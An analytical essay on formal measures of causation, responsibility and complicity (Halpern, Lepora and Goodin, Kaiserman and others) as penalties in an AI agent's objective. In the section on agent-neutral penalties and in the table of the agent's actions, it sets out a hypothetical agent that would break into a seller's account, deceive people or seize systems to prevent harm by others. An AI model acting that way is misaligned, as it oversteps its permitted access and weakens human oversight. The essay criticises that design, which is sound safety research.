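# Formal Measures of Responsibility and Blame as Penalties for Complicity

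## Complicity as a cost in an agent's objective

Complicity is contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. A neighbour who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, is complicit in the burglary. Lawyers and moral philosophers treat such people as secondary wrongdoers. Since 2004, computer scientists have also tried to quantify complicity, using formal measures of how responsible or blameworthy one agent is for an outcome that several agents helped to cause.

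A numerical measure of responsibility could be useful in designing AI agents, which choose actions in pursuit of an objective. A designer could subtract the agent's own responsibility for harm from its reward, so that helping a fraudster would lower its reward even though the fraudster commits the fraud. Whether an existing measure could serve this purpose depends on how it behaves when many agents contribute, when more agents contribute than the harm required, and when the agent itself looks for ways to lower its measured responsibility.

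### Contributing to someone else's wrong

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, since they are co-principals and each bears full responsibility for the result. Pardoning a crime that is wholly in the past falls short of complicity because it contributes nothing to the crime. Lepora and Goodin tie the degree of complicity to such things as how proximate, reversible or frequent the contribution was. Below, the principal wrongdoer is the agent who commits the main wrong, and a contributor is any agent whose act helps it to happen, even if the wrong would have happened without that help.

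That last clause is disputed. One can read a remark of Solzhenitsyn's (let the lie come into the world, but not through me) as implying that a person can get dirty hands from a wrong without making any difference to it. Gardner (2007) denies this in *Complicity and Causality*. On his account, principals and accomplices both make a causal difference, but accomplices do so through principals, by affecting the difference that principals make. If that is right, a causal model is the right place to look for accomplices, but it needs a notion of causal contribution that still works when the wrong would have happened anyway.

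### Two ways to penalise harm

Let R(a) be the reward an agent expects from action a. Let λ be the penalty weight, the number that sets how much reward the agent gives up to lower its penalty by one unit. An agent-neutral penalty subtracts the harm itself, whoever brings it about:

U(a) = R(a) − λ · H(a)

where H(a) is the harm to expect if the agent does a. An agent-relative penalty subtracts only the agent's own part:

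Uᵢ(a) = R(a) − λ · ρᵢ(a)

where ρᵢ(a) is agent i's responsibility for the harm. Researchers have already published objectives of this second kind.

The subscript marks the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative objectives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the philosopher Derek Parfit introduced these terms in 1984, calling a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Two agents with the first objective both want less harm in the world, while two agents with the second each want their own ρ to be small.

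In the encyclopedia's example, an agent that aims to reduce stealing overall should commit one theft if doing so prevents five. If it aims only to minimise its own stealing, the five thefts by other people give it no reason to steal. An AI agent with an agent-neutral penalty aims to reduce harm overall, so it has a reason to stop other wrongdoers. Because the formula puts no limit on the means, the agent will deceive people, lock them out of their accounts or take over their systems whenever λ times the harm averted exceeds what it loses by doing so. Even if the designer adds such steps to the list of harms, the agent will still commit one harm to prevent several by other people.

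That willingness to trade also lets anyone who can credibly threaten a larger harm control the agent. Gardner describes kidnappers who order their captive to torture one innocent person to death, and threaten to do the same to a hundred people if the captive refuses. An agent that minimises total harm has to obey.

Gardner's own sympathies are agent-neutral, and the kidnapper case does give the captive a reason to comply as well as a reason to refuse, since a hundred people die if the captive refuses. The encyclopedia notes the usual complaint that refusing looks self-indulgent because it keeps one's own soul pure at other people's expense. A designer can avoid that complaint by having reasons unrelated to purity. Gardner gives a better reason, which is that most agents are better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. Even if only the total amount of wrongdoing matters in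 the end, there are therefore agent-neutral reasons to behave in an agent-relative way in a wide range of cases. An AI agent that has to guess at strangers' plans from a few messages seems to be a strong example.

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. Its hard constraints, a short list of things Claude must never do, restrict Claude's own actions and do not set goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, for example, but the constraints do not require it always to act to prevent one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude should therefore not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop somebody else's attack, and accepts this unattractive result for the sake of predictability and reliability. Another advantage is that Claude can always satisfy every constraint at once by declining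 to act, whereas no agent could be sure of satisfying a rule that other people must not cause harm.

An agent-relative penalty has a loophole if the agent adds up its responsibility over a long run of tasks. The agent then has a reason to help with one fraud today if that spares it from helping with three next week. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for the reason against stealing. The repair is to make the reason relative to the time as well as to the agent, so that only what the agent does now counts.

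### Why a yes-or-no rule is too coarse

The simplest ρ is 1 if the agent is complicit and 0 otherwise. This works badly for an agent whose actions affect many people, because nearly everything it does contributes at least indirectly to some harm.

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that if reasons against doing harm are weightier than reasons to confer benefits, as is commonly held, everyone should do as little as possible. A drive to the supermarket, for example, slightly delays other road users. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which child they conceive. The people born as a result, and their descendants, will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. On the common view, the lives saved do not make up for the lives lost. MacAskill and Mogensen present this as a problem for that view, not as a recommendation.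 One reply they reject is that harm does not count as one's own when the causal chain runs through other people's voluntary acts. A theory of complicity could not use that reply anyway, because complicity consists of such chains.

If every action except doing nothing scores 1 for complicity, the penalty subtracts the same λ from the objective for each of those actions and leaves their order unchanged. The agent does nothing if λ is large, and if λ is small it does whatever it would have done without the penalty. The penalty for forging a document is the same as for correcting the spelling in one. Counting only contributions above some threshold would require a scale on which to set the threshold, and that scale would already be a graded measure.

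Grading the penalty is not enough by itself, because many tiny penalties can add up to a prohibitive one. The philosopher Nye credits Shelly Kagan, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith with the argument that absolute constraints on harming lead to paralysis under risk, and contends that remote effects undermine non-absolute constraints too. The measure therefore has to give roughly zero to remote effects that the agent has no way to foresee. It can do this by counting only how far the act raised the probability of the harm, by the agent's own estimate. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that a person has no more reason to expect a given remote harm from driving than from staying at home, and on that assumption the measure gives zero for the harm.

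Anthropic says bright lines make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that they can go wrong when a model follows them too rigidly. Its hard constraints therefore apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that an action falls in a forbidden category. In other cases, Claude is meant to weigh harms by degree, considering factors such as the counterfactual impact of its action, whether it would be the proximate cause, and how responsible it would be. In Anthropic's example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Claude's constitution leaves this weighing to judgement and assigns no numbers, so a formal measure would have to supply them.

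### Causal models

Most of the formal measures start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) introduces the idea with a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either source is enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), and if the wood is so wet that it takes both, it is FF = min(L, MD).

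The equals sign assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. Dropping the match sets FF to 1, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make the arsonist drop a match.

Halpern uses background variables, whose values come from outside the model, to determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist wants to start a fire. A context is one setting of these variables. In a model without feedback loops, a context determines every other variable, because solving the equations in order gives each one exactly one value. The equations are deterministic, so any uncertainty is about which context is the real one or which model is right.

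Interventions make the model useful for assigning responsibility. We work out what would have happened without the match by replacing the equation for MD with MD = 0, leaving every other equation unchanged, and solving again in the same context. The forest still burns if lightning struck and either source alone was enough, but it survives if there was no lightning.

Every verdict depends on the causal model used. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's cancer. He considers this a merit because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world. When an agent is penalized for complicity, whoever chooses the model's variables therefore determines which acts can be penalized.

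Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, adapt this framework to agents that must choose, citing autonomous AI agents as one reason. They add an action variable, whose values are the agent's options, and a probability, set before the agent acts, for each combination of model and context.

### Five writers and a dishonest seller

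One example will serve to compare the measures. A dishonest seller wants to pass an online marketplace's check. The seller passes if it decides to submit and at least three of five writing agents give it a fake testimonial. Let P = 1 if the seller submits, let Xᵢ = 1 if writing agent i supplies a fake testimonial, and let F = 1 if the fraud succeeds:

F = 1 if P = 1 and X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ ≥ 3; otherwise F = 0.

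The context fixes what the seller and each writer decide. The seller is the principal wrongdoer and the writers are contributors.

If the seller submits and exactly three agents write, including agent 1, then setting X₁ to 0 by intervention leaves two testimonials, and F drops to 0. Agent 1's act was pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If all five write, the same intervention leaves four testimonials and the fraud still succeeds. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were at work than it needed. Halpern's voting example has the same structure. Under the definition of causation he uses, every supporter is a cause of a candidate's victory whether the vote was 6–5 or 11–0, yet each supporter seems less responsible for the 11–0 result. Causation is all-or-nothing, so something else must explain why responsibility seems to decrease.

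The example also shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose that the other four agents have written their testimonials, that the seller pays 1 for a testimonial, that λ = 5, and that the harm is 1 if the fraud succeeds. Agent 1 could also break into the seller's account and cancel the submission, which would take 0.5 in effort. Suppose also that agent 1 has zero responsibility for the fraud if it either refuses or breaks in.

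| Agent 1's action | Reward | F | Agent-neutral objective | Agent-relative objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the testimonial | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1 − 5ρ |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Break into the account | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent-neutral agent breaks in. If the designer removes that option, the agent writes the testimonial, because the fraud succeeds either way and the penalty is the same for both remaining actions. The agent-neutral penalty therefore fails in two ways, since it gives the agent a reason to attack the seller and no reason to stop helping. The agent-relative agent never breaks in, and it refuses to write the testimonial as long as ρ is above 0.2 (the payment divided by λ). When four others have already written testimonials, whether ρ exceeds 0.2 depends entirely on the measure used.

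Assigning zero responsibility to refusing is an assumption that some philosophers would contest. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice must perform a contributing action, which supports the assumption, but Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes be enough. If the measure compared refusing with breaking in and gave the refusal a responsibility of 1, refusing would be worth −5 and the agent would regain its reason to break in. An agent-relative penalty keeps its advantage only if the measure compares each act with a suitable alternative, called the baseline.

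### Four tests for a measure

To serve as ρ, a measure should pass four tests.

1. *It scores real helpers above zero.* When three agents write and the fraud succeeds, each of the three has helped, and a measure that gives any of them zero has missed an accomplice.

2. *It does not vanish when help is plentiful.* The obvious measure is 1 if the harm would have failed without the act and 0 otherwise. It handles three writers correctly. With five it gives every one of them zero, so all five take the payment and the fraud costs none of them anything.

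3. *The agent can compute it before acting.* A penalty has to rank the options at the moment of choice, when agent 1 may not know how many others will write. A score that depends on how things turned out is still usable if the agent can average it over the contexts it considers possible, with the kind of prior probabilities that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build in.

4. *Lowering it lowers the harm or the agent's real part in it.* An agent that optimises will take the cheapest route to a smaller number. Refusing to write is a real reduction in its part. But if the score shrinks as the number of writers grows, agent 1 can recruit a sixth writer and go on writing, and the seller's customers are no better off.

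## What makes one accomplice worse than another

The fourth test is whether a lower score reflects a smaller real part in the harm. Applying it requires an independent account of what makes one helper's part larger than another's. Criminal law is of little use here, because in many legal systems anyone who knowingly helps with a crime is guilty of it, however small the help. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) cites cases in which holding a thief's baby while he robbed a cash register counted as theft, and bringing a bootlegger his lunch counted as making illegal liquor. Judges can usually take the size of the contribution into account at sentencing, but in England an accomplice to murder receives a mandatory life sentence even for fairly trivial help.

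### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin offer a finer scale. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) makes the blameworthiness of a complicit act a function of four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes. A published summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out:

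CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is complicit blameworthiness, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. The book's general formula lists the four factors without saying how they combine, so the choice of factors deserves more weight than the arithmetic. The arithmetic is consistent with the book's explicit claim that an agent who is not responsible for contributing has no blame for complicity, because RF multiplies both terms and CB is therefore zero whenever RF is zero.

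Responsibility requires that the agent act voluntarily, know that it is contributing, and know that what it contributes to is wrong. If any of the three is missing, RF is zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but bears no blame for it. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because "knowledge" here includes whatever the agent could and should have found out.

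The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, regardless of how guilty the person who commits it is. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. The law has trouble with cases like this because it makes the accomplice's guilt depend on the principal's. In one of Kaiserman's examples, D hands P a gun, falsely tells him it holds blanks, and encourages him to frighten somebody with it. P kills the victim without meaning to, so he has not committed murder, and D therefore cannot be an accomplice to murder.

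### Measuring the contribution

The contribution factor has the most parts and comes closest to what a causal model can compute. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution definitely essential if every possible path to the wrong requires it, and potentially essential if only some paths do. A back-up assassin is potentially essential even if the first assassin's shot kills the victim, because the first gun might have jammed. Each member of a firing squad whose bullets all strike at once is also potentially essential.

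Centrality turns this into a number. List the ways in which the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and take the share in which the act is necessary:

centrality = (total probability of the paths that need the act) / (total probability of all the paths)

In the example of the five writers, assume the seller is certain to submit and each of the other four writes independently with probability 1/2. If agent 1 writes, the fraud succeeds when at least two of the others write, which has probability 11/16. Agent 1's testimonial is necessary when exactly two of them write, which has probability 6/16. Treating each successful combination as a path gives agent 1 a centrality of 6/11, or about 0.55. This drops to about 0.05 if the others each write with probability 0.9, and to zero if all four are certain to write. Agent 1 can compute centrality before acting, as the third test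 requires. Lepora and Goodin intend this because they hold that morality should guide action and so should judge acts by what one could expect at the time. But centrality nearly disappears when the others are very likely to help, so it fails the second test.

The other parts adjust the contribution for its place in the sequence of events. A contribution is less proximate when many chance events and choices still lie between it and the wrong. Lepora and Goodin discount such contributions because they are less certain to end in the wrong. But a probability-weighted measure like centrality may already allow for that, so a separate discount risks counting the same uncertainty twice. Reversibility is distinct from proximity, because an early act that locks in everything that follows strongly influences the wrong despite its distance. Timing matters too, since condoning a wrong after the fact can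 sustain a practice and so contribute to the next wrong.

Helpers also differ in whether they help devise the plan (plan-makers) or follow one that others have made (plan-takers). Plan-takers who adopt the plan as their own tend to adjust to one another to make it succeed, while those who merely accept it do only what it specifies.

A helper can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin describe a doctor who, for a huge fee, prescribes drugs that a woman will use to keep her husband asleep while she meets her lover. The doctor does not share her purpose, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He is clearly complicit, but he would be worse if he shared her purpose.

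### What the purpose term does

This example shows how the factors combine, with each scored from 0 to 1. The fraud has a badness of 0.6, and centrality stands in for the whole contribution factor.

| Agent | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer who wants only the fee | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Writer who also wants customers cheated | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Writer acting under threat | 0 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
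| Sympathiser who contributes nothing | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The sympathiser did nothing to help but scores higher than the paid writer. The second term does not include badness either, so someone who hoped just as strongly for a murder would also score 0.5.

Lepora and Goodin would reject the last row, because they do not count acts that could never make a causal difference as complicity. The summary likewise classes an agent with CF = 0 as not complicit. One can also argue that nobody can *know* they are contributing when they are not, which would set the sympathiser's RF to zero. On either view, the score drops abruptly to zero when the contribution reaches zero. If the second writer cuts its contribution from 0.55 to 0.01, its score falls from 0.83 to about 0.51, and removing the last hundredth takes it to zero. A product such as RF × BF × CF × (1 + SP) would work better as a penalty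 in an agent's objective. It still ranks the malicious writer above the mercenary one, at about 0.50 against 0.33, but it shrinks smoothly to zero as the contribution does.

One may also doubt that sharing a purpose belongs on this scale. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of an agent's blame (how much of what the group did it covers) from its degree. A single number cannot record the two separately. They argue that shared intentions widen the scope, so that a member is also to blame for the other members' contributions.

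### Whether complicity needs a causal contribution

The sympathiser's score is an oddity of the arithmetic, but some philosophers think people can be complicit without causing anything. The best-known, Christopher Kutz, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a group's wrong because of a participatory intention, meaning that they act in order to do their part in something the group does together. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that no single crew made a difference to the outcome, yet it seems wrong to excuse all of them for that reason.

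This approach easily passes the second test, because a participant's intention does not weaken as more people join. It has trouble with hired helpers. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participating in a project from the inside with contributing to it from the outside. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A writing agent that sells one testimonial to a stranger seems to be in the householder's position, and a measure that counted only participants could leave the agent out.

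Another problem with the Dresden argument is that it infers that a crew was not a cause from the claim that it made no difference, and many theories of causation reject that inference. Even a theory that requires a cause to make some difference can count a difference to when or how the city burned. A tiny or imperceptible contribution is still a contribution, though it is unclear how much to blame each person for it.

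Giving up the causal condition also has a drawback. Many fishing crews can exhaust a fishery without a common plan, so no shared intention identifies the people responsible. Their causal involvement separates them from bystanders. More generally, holding people accountable for an event assumes that what they did helps explain why it happened. These seem good reasons to keep the condition, at least for a penalty meant to change what an agent contributes.

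Kaiserman shows how help can be a cause of a crime even if the crime would have happened without it. In *State v. Tally* (1894), four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man, and the defendant stopped a telegraph operator from sending the victim a warning. The prosecution could not prove that the warning would have saved him. On Kaiserman's account, several events together cause an effect if they are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them is. The brothers' resolve alone left the victim some chance of escape, and stopping the telegram removed that chance. The defendant's act was therefore a necessary part of a sufficient group of events, and so contributed to causing the death.

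Kaiserman then gives each member of such a group a degree of contribution. For causes X₁ to Xₙ of an effect Y, against background conditions b,

contribution of Xᵢ = P(Y | Xᵢ, b) / [P(Y | X₁, b) + … + P(Y | Xₙ, b)]

One way to measure an event's contribution to a harm is by how close it came to being sufficient by itself. Suppose that a gas leak and a short circuit together start a fire. If the leak alone would make a fire 90% likely and the short circuit alone would make it 10% likely, their contributions are 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose that a killer bought his gun from one accomplice and learned the victim's whereabouts from another. The gun seller contributed little if guns were easy to get and the victim was hard to find. These shares are harder to work out when a harm is overdetermined, because more than one group of events is then sufficient.

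On this basis Kaiserman proposes to abolish accomplice liability. Helpers would instead be guilty of a new offence, contributing to the causing of a death or a wound, and the sentence would increase with the degree of contribution. He rejects punishing helpers simply for raising the risk of harm, arguing that this treats a seller whose gun killed someone the same as a seller whose customer lost the gun on the way home. The objection matters less for an agent's objective, because the agent cannot tell when it chooses which seller it will turn out to be, so the penalty has to average over both cases.

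### Whether the wrongdoer's free choice reduces the helper's part

In law, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person traditionally breaks the chain of causation. If a penalty for complicity followed the same rule, it would be close to zero for helpers, since nearly all complicity depends on somebody else's choice. Kaiserman interprets the doctrine more narrowly. He thinks lawyers who ask whether the chain is broken are asking whether the first agent left the second any reasonable alternative. Someone who threatens to kill P unless P injures the victim is fully responsible for the injury, because the threat is sufficient for it. Handing P a knife contributes to the injury but is not sufficient for it, so the person who does this is partly responsible.

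Blomberg goes further in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* with a pair of cases. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. In *Testimony*, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing this too has a 0.8 probability of leading to Mouzone's death. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but freely decides to kill Mouzone and does.

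Blomberg begins with what an agent controls directly, namely its decisions and bodily movements. In one case Stringer moves his finger, and in the other he moves his lips and tongue. Both times he moves in order to bring about Mouzone's death, and he brings it about in the way he foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar can be fully to blame as well, because one person's blame does not reduce another's.

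Kaiserman would presumably call Stringer only partly responsible in *Testimony*. But the shot in *Lone Killer* was no more certain to kill than the conversation was. To treat the cases differently, one has to hold fixed that the gun works while leaving Omar's decision open, and Kaiserman acknowledges that causal claims depend on such choices about which facts to hold fixed. A measure of how much the act raised the probability of harm gives the two cases the same score, provided that Mouzone would otherwise have been equally safe in both. Adding a discount for Omar's free choice would also reward an agent for working through other people.

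Blomberg's main argument covers helpers who intend the wrong. He finds it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about another's wrong are also to blame for it, though less than fully. The main argument therefore doesn't cover a paid writer who foresees the fraud but doesn't want it. That writer may deserve a lower score than Stringer because of this lack of intent, rather than because of the seller's freedom.

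### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Asking people might settle such weightings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read a story about a hacked bank account. Participants rated each agent's causal role, blame and foresight from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that agent.

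In the first study, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking accounts. They rated the AI at 80 for causality and the user at 42. A second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the user specified. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user higher, at 82, and the AI at 62. When the AI chose both the goal and the means, the ratings were about the same as when it chose only the means.

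For the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. The mean ratings from the original and swapped stories were:

| Instructor and executor | Instruction | Causality: instructor | Causality: executor | Blame: instructor | Blame: executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | Hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructs human | Hack accounts | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
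| Human instructs AI | Make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs human | Make money | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

Participants put more blame on whoever chose to hack when the instruction was only to make money, but when the instruction was to hack, they put more on the human, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. An AI that gave the criminal order received about 30 points less blame than a human who gave the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous.

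In both versions of the hacking order, participants thought the outcome was about as likely without one agent as without the other. Yet they rated the two agents' causal roles about 20 points apart when the human gave the order and 28 points apart when the AI did. A measure based only on counterfactual difference would not reproduce these judgements.

The last two studies added more agents. Adding the AI's developer lowered the human user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. In the version where the user had asked only for money, splitting the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted cut the user's causality rating from 51 to 25. The added agents did not change what the user had done, and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed total.

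All five studies used one kind of crime and asked for opinions about a fictional case, so the exact numbers may not apply in other settings. The results are still a reason not to fit a penalty to popular judgement. An AI agent with such a penalty would be penalised less than a human for giving the same order, and its users' measured part in a harm would be smaller if somebody described the system as two components instead of one.

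### Intention as a measure of shared purpose

The formula leaves shared purpose to judgement, but a formal definition of intention might supply it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its act been unable to affect that outcome. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which allows them to compute what it would have done. Let a be the act, O a set of outcome variables, and REF a reference set of alternative acts. The test holds O at the values that a would give it, and asks whether some alternative is then at least as good:

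E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF of E[u(a′, with O held at the values a gives it)]

The agent intends to affect every variable in O if O passes this test and no smaller part of O does. It intends a particular value of O if it considers that value possible and no other possible value has higher expected utility.

One of their examples shows why O may have to be a set. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. If he benefits only from Rufus's death, he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends to kill only Rufus. If he benefits from each death, he would still have a reason to plant it if just one of them were going to die anyway. He would lose his motive only if both were, so the definition correctly says that he intends both deaths.

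Now apply the test to agent 1, when exactly two other writers have supplied testimonials and the alternative is to refuse. How the seller pays turns out to matter:

- *A fee on delivery.* With the fee held fixed, refusing is just as good as writing. Agent 1 intends to get the fee and does not intend the fraud.
- *A bonus for everyone if the fraud succeeds.* With the fraud's success held fixed, agent 1 gets the bonus even if it refuses. It therefore intends the fraud.
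- *A bonus on success, for those who wrote.* With success held fixed, a refusal still forfeits the bonus, so fixing the fraud alone does not remove the motive. Fixing the bonus does. Agent 1 intends only the bonus, although it needs the fraud to succeed in order to be paid.

The last verdict is hard to accept, and it lets the seller easily keep its helpers' purposes officially innocent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the variables in the model. They discuss a runaway trolley that will stop before killing five people only if it hits a man on a side track. Someone who diverts it intends the man's death if the model has one variable for both the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if the model has a variable for each.

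The definition would need two further adjustments before it could replace SP. It is binary, whereas Lepora and Goodin's purposes overlap to varying extents and guide action more or less strongly. It also requires a utility function, and a penalised agent's utility already includes the penalty, so a penalty that depended on intention would depend on itself. The designer could avoid this circularity by applying the definition to the reward R alone.

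Intention cannot replace contribution in any case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider Jones, who poisons Smith while a third man, Black, stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if he does not. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero on their definition, because poisoning did not raise its probability. Jones still intended to kill Smith and was an actual cause of his death. Those are separate facts about him, and a causal measure can supply only some of the facts that the formula needs:

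| Factor | What a causal measure could supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Nothing | How much each harm matters, which the designer must set |
| Voluntariness | The options open to the agent and, with a utility function, their costs | How much pressure excuses |
| Knowledge of contributing | The effects the agent expects, given its probabilities | What it should have found out |
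| Knowledge of the wrong | Nothing | Whether the agent knew, or should have known, that the act was wrong |
| Essentiality and centrality | Whether, and how probably, the harm needs the act | Credit for help that is certain to be redundant |
| Proximity | The chance events and choices still to come | Any weight for closeness beyond its effect on probability |
| Reversibility | Later chances to undo the act, if the model includes them | Whether anyone ought to take those chances |
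| Timing | The effect on later wrongs, if the model includes them | Approval that has no effects |
| Planning role and responsiveness | The difference that the agent's planning and adjusting make | Whether it embraces the plan or merely goes along |
| Shared purpose | Nothing from the equations alone; with a utility function, a yes-or-no test of intention | How strong the purpose is and how far it overlaps with the wrongdoer's |

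## Who counts as a cause when several agents contribute

A penalty that grows with an agent's causal part in a harm should be zero when the agent had no part in it, so the designer first needs a rule for who counts as a cause. A rule that is too strict exempts accomplices, while one that is too loose penalizes agents for harms they had no part in. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes that a universal mathematical definition of causation has proved elusive, and that some researchers have stopped looking for one. A designer can manage without one because the rule is largely a separate component. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that other counterfactual definitions of causation could replace the one they use without affecting the rest of their theory. The designer can therefore choose a rule by whether it gives acceptable verdicts on the cases a complicity penalty would cover.

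### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both occur and some alternative value x′ would have prevented φ:

[X ← x′] ¬φ

The brackets contain the intervention, and ¬ means "not".

The but-for test fails when two assassins shoot a victim and both bullets pierce his heart at the same moment. Let A₁ be 1 if the first assassin shoots, A₂ be 1 if the second shoots, and V be 1 if the victim dies, so that V = max(A₁, A₂). If either A₁ or A₂ is set to 0, the other keeps V at 1, so neither assassin is a but-for cause of the death.

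A killer who acts alone can also fail the but-for test. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) discusses a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and kills the victim, who would have died anyway, so his shot is not a but-for cause even though nobody else fired. This is preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a backup can, whereas the two simultaneous bullets overdetermine the death.

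### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) to replace the but-for test. An act passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without the act. An act can pass even if other sets of conditions were also sufficient for the outcome.

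Both assassins count as causes. A set containing only the first shot is sufficient for the victim's death, and removing that shot leaves nothing in the set to kill the victim. The same holds for the second shot. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) describes this as the intuitive verdict when two soldiers shoot someone simultaneously.

The difficulty lies in the word "sufficient". Halpern considers a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poison did not kill her, yet the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, since she dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act. Wright replies that Pamela must also be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but does not see how it helps without a definition of "sufficient".

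Beckers supplies one by treating the equations of a causal model as Wright's causal laws. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields it whatever values all the other variables take. Poisoned tea fails this condition if the model has a variable for whether Pamela is alive when the poison takes effect. With that variable and David's shot both set to 0, the equation no longer gives her death. X = x is then a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there are other variables W, with values w, such that:

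1. X = x, W = w and Y = y all hold in the actual context.
2. X = x and W = w are together sufficient for Y = y.
3. W = w is not sufficient without X = x.

A NESS cause is anything linked to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. The trainee's shot qualifies because it was sufficient for the death, regardless of the supervisor's plans.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl stayed closer to the but-for test. They ask whether the outcome depends on the act under some contingency, meaning with certain other variables set by intervention. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build their graded score on the original version of this definition, from 2001. It has three conditions:

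1. *Both events occur.* X = x and φ are true in the actual context.
2. *The outcome depends on the act under a permitted contingency.* The model's variables divide into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome. For some alternative x′ and some values w:
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
   - (b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
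3. *Nothing is superfluous.* No smaller part of X satisfies the conditions.

Part (a) applies the but-for test under the contingency. Part (b) requires that the outcome still occur under the contingency if the agent acts as it actually did, even when any of the variables in Z return to their actual values. The third condition keeps "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as a cause of a fire.

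The first assassin is a cause because, under the contingency that the second does not shoot, the victim dies if the first shoots and lives if he does not. The second assassin is a cause by the same reasoning.

This version allows too many contingencies. In a case that Pearl devised with Mark Hopkins, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In the actual case, A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of death because it considers a contingency in which B shoots and C does not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005, as Halpern recounts in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). Part (b) must now hold even when only some of the variables in W take their contingency values. If C does not shoot and B does not shoot either, as in the actual case, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no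 longer a cause.

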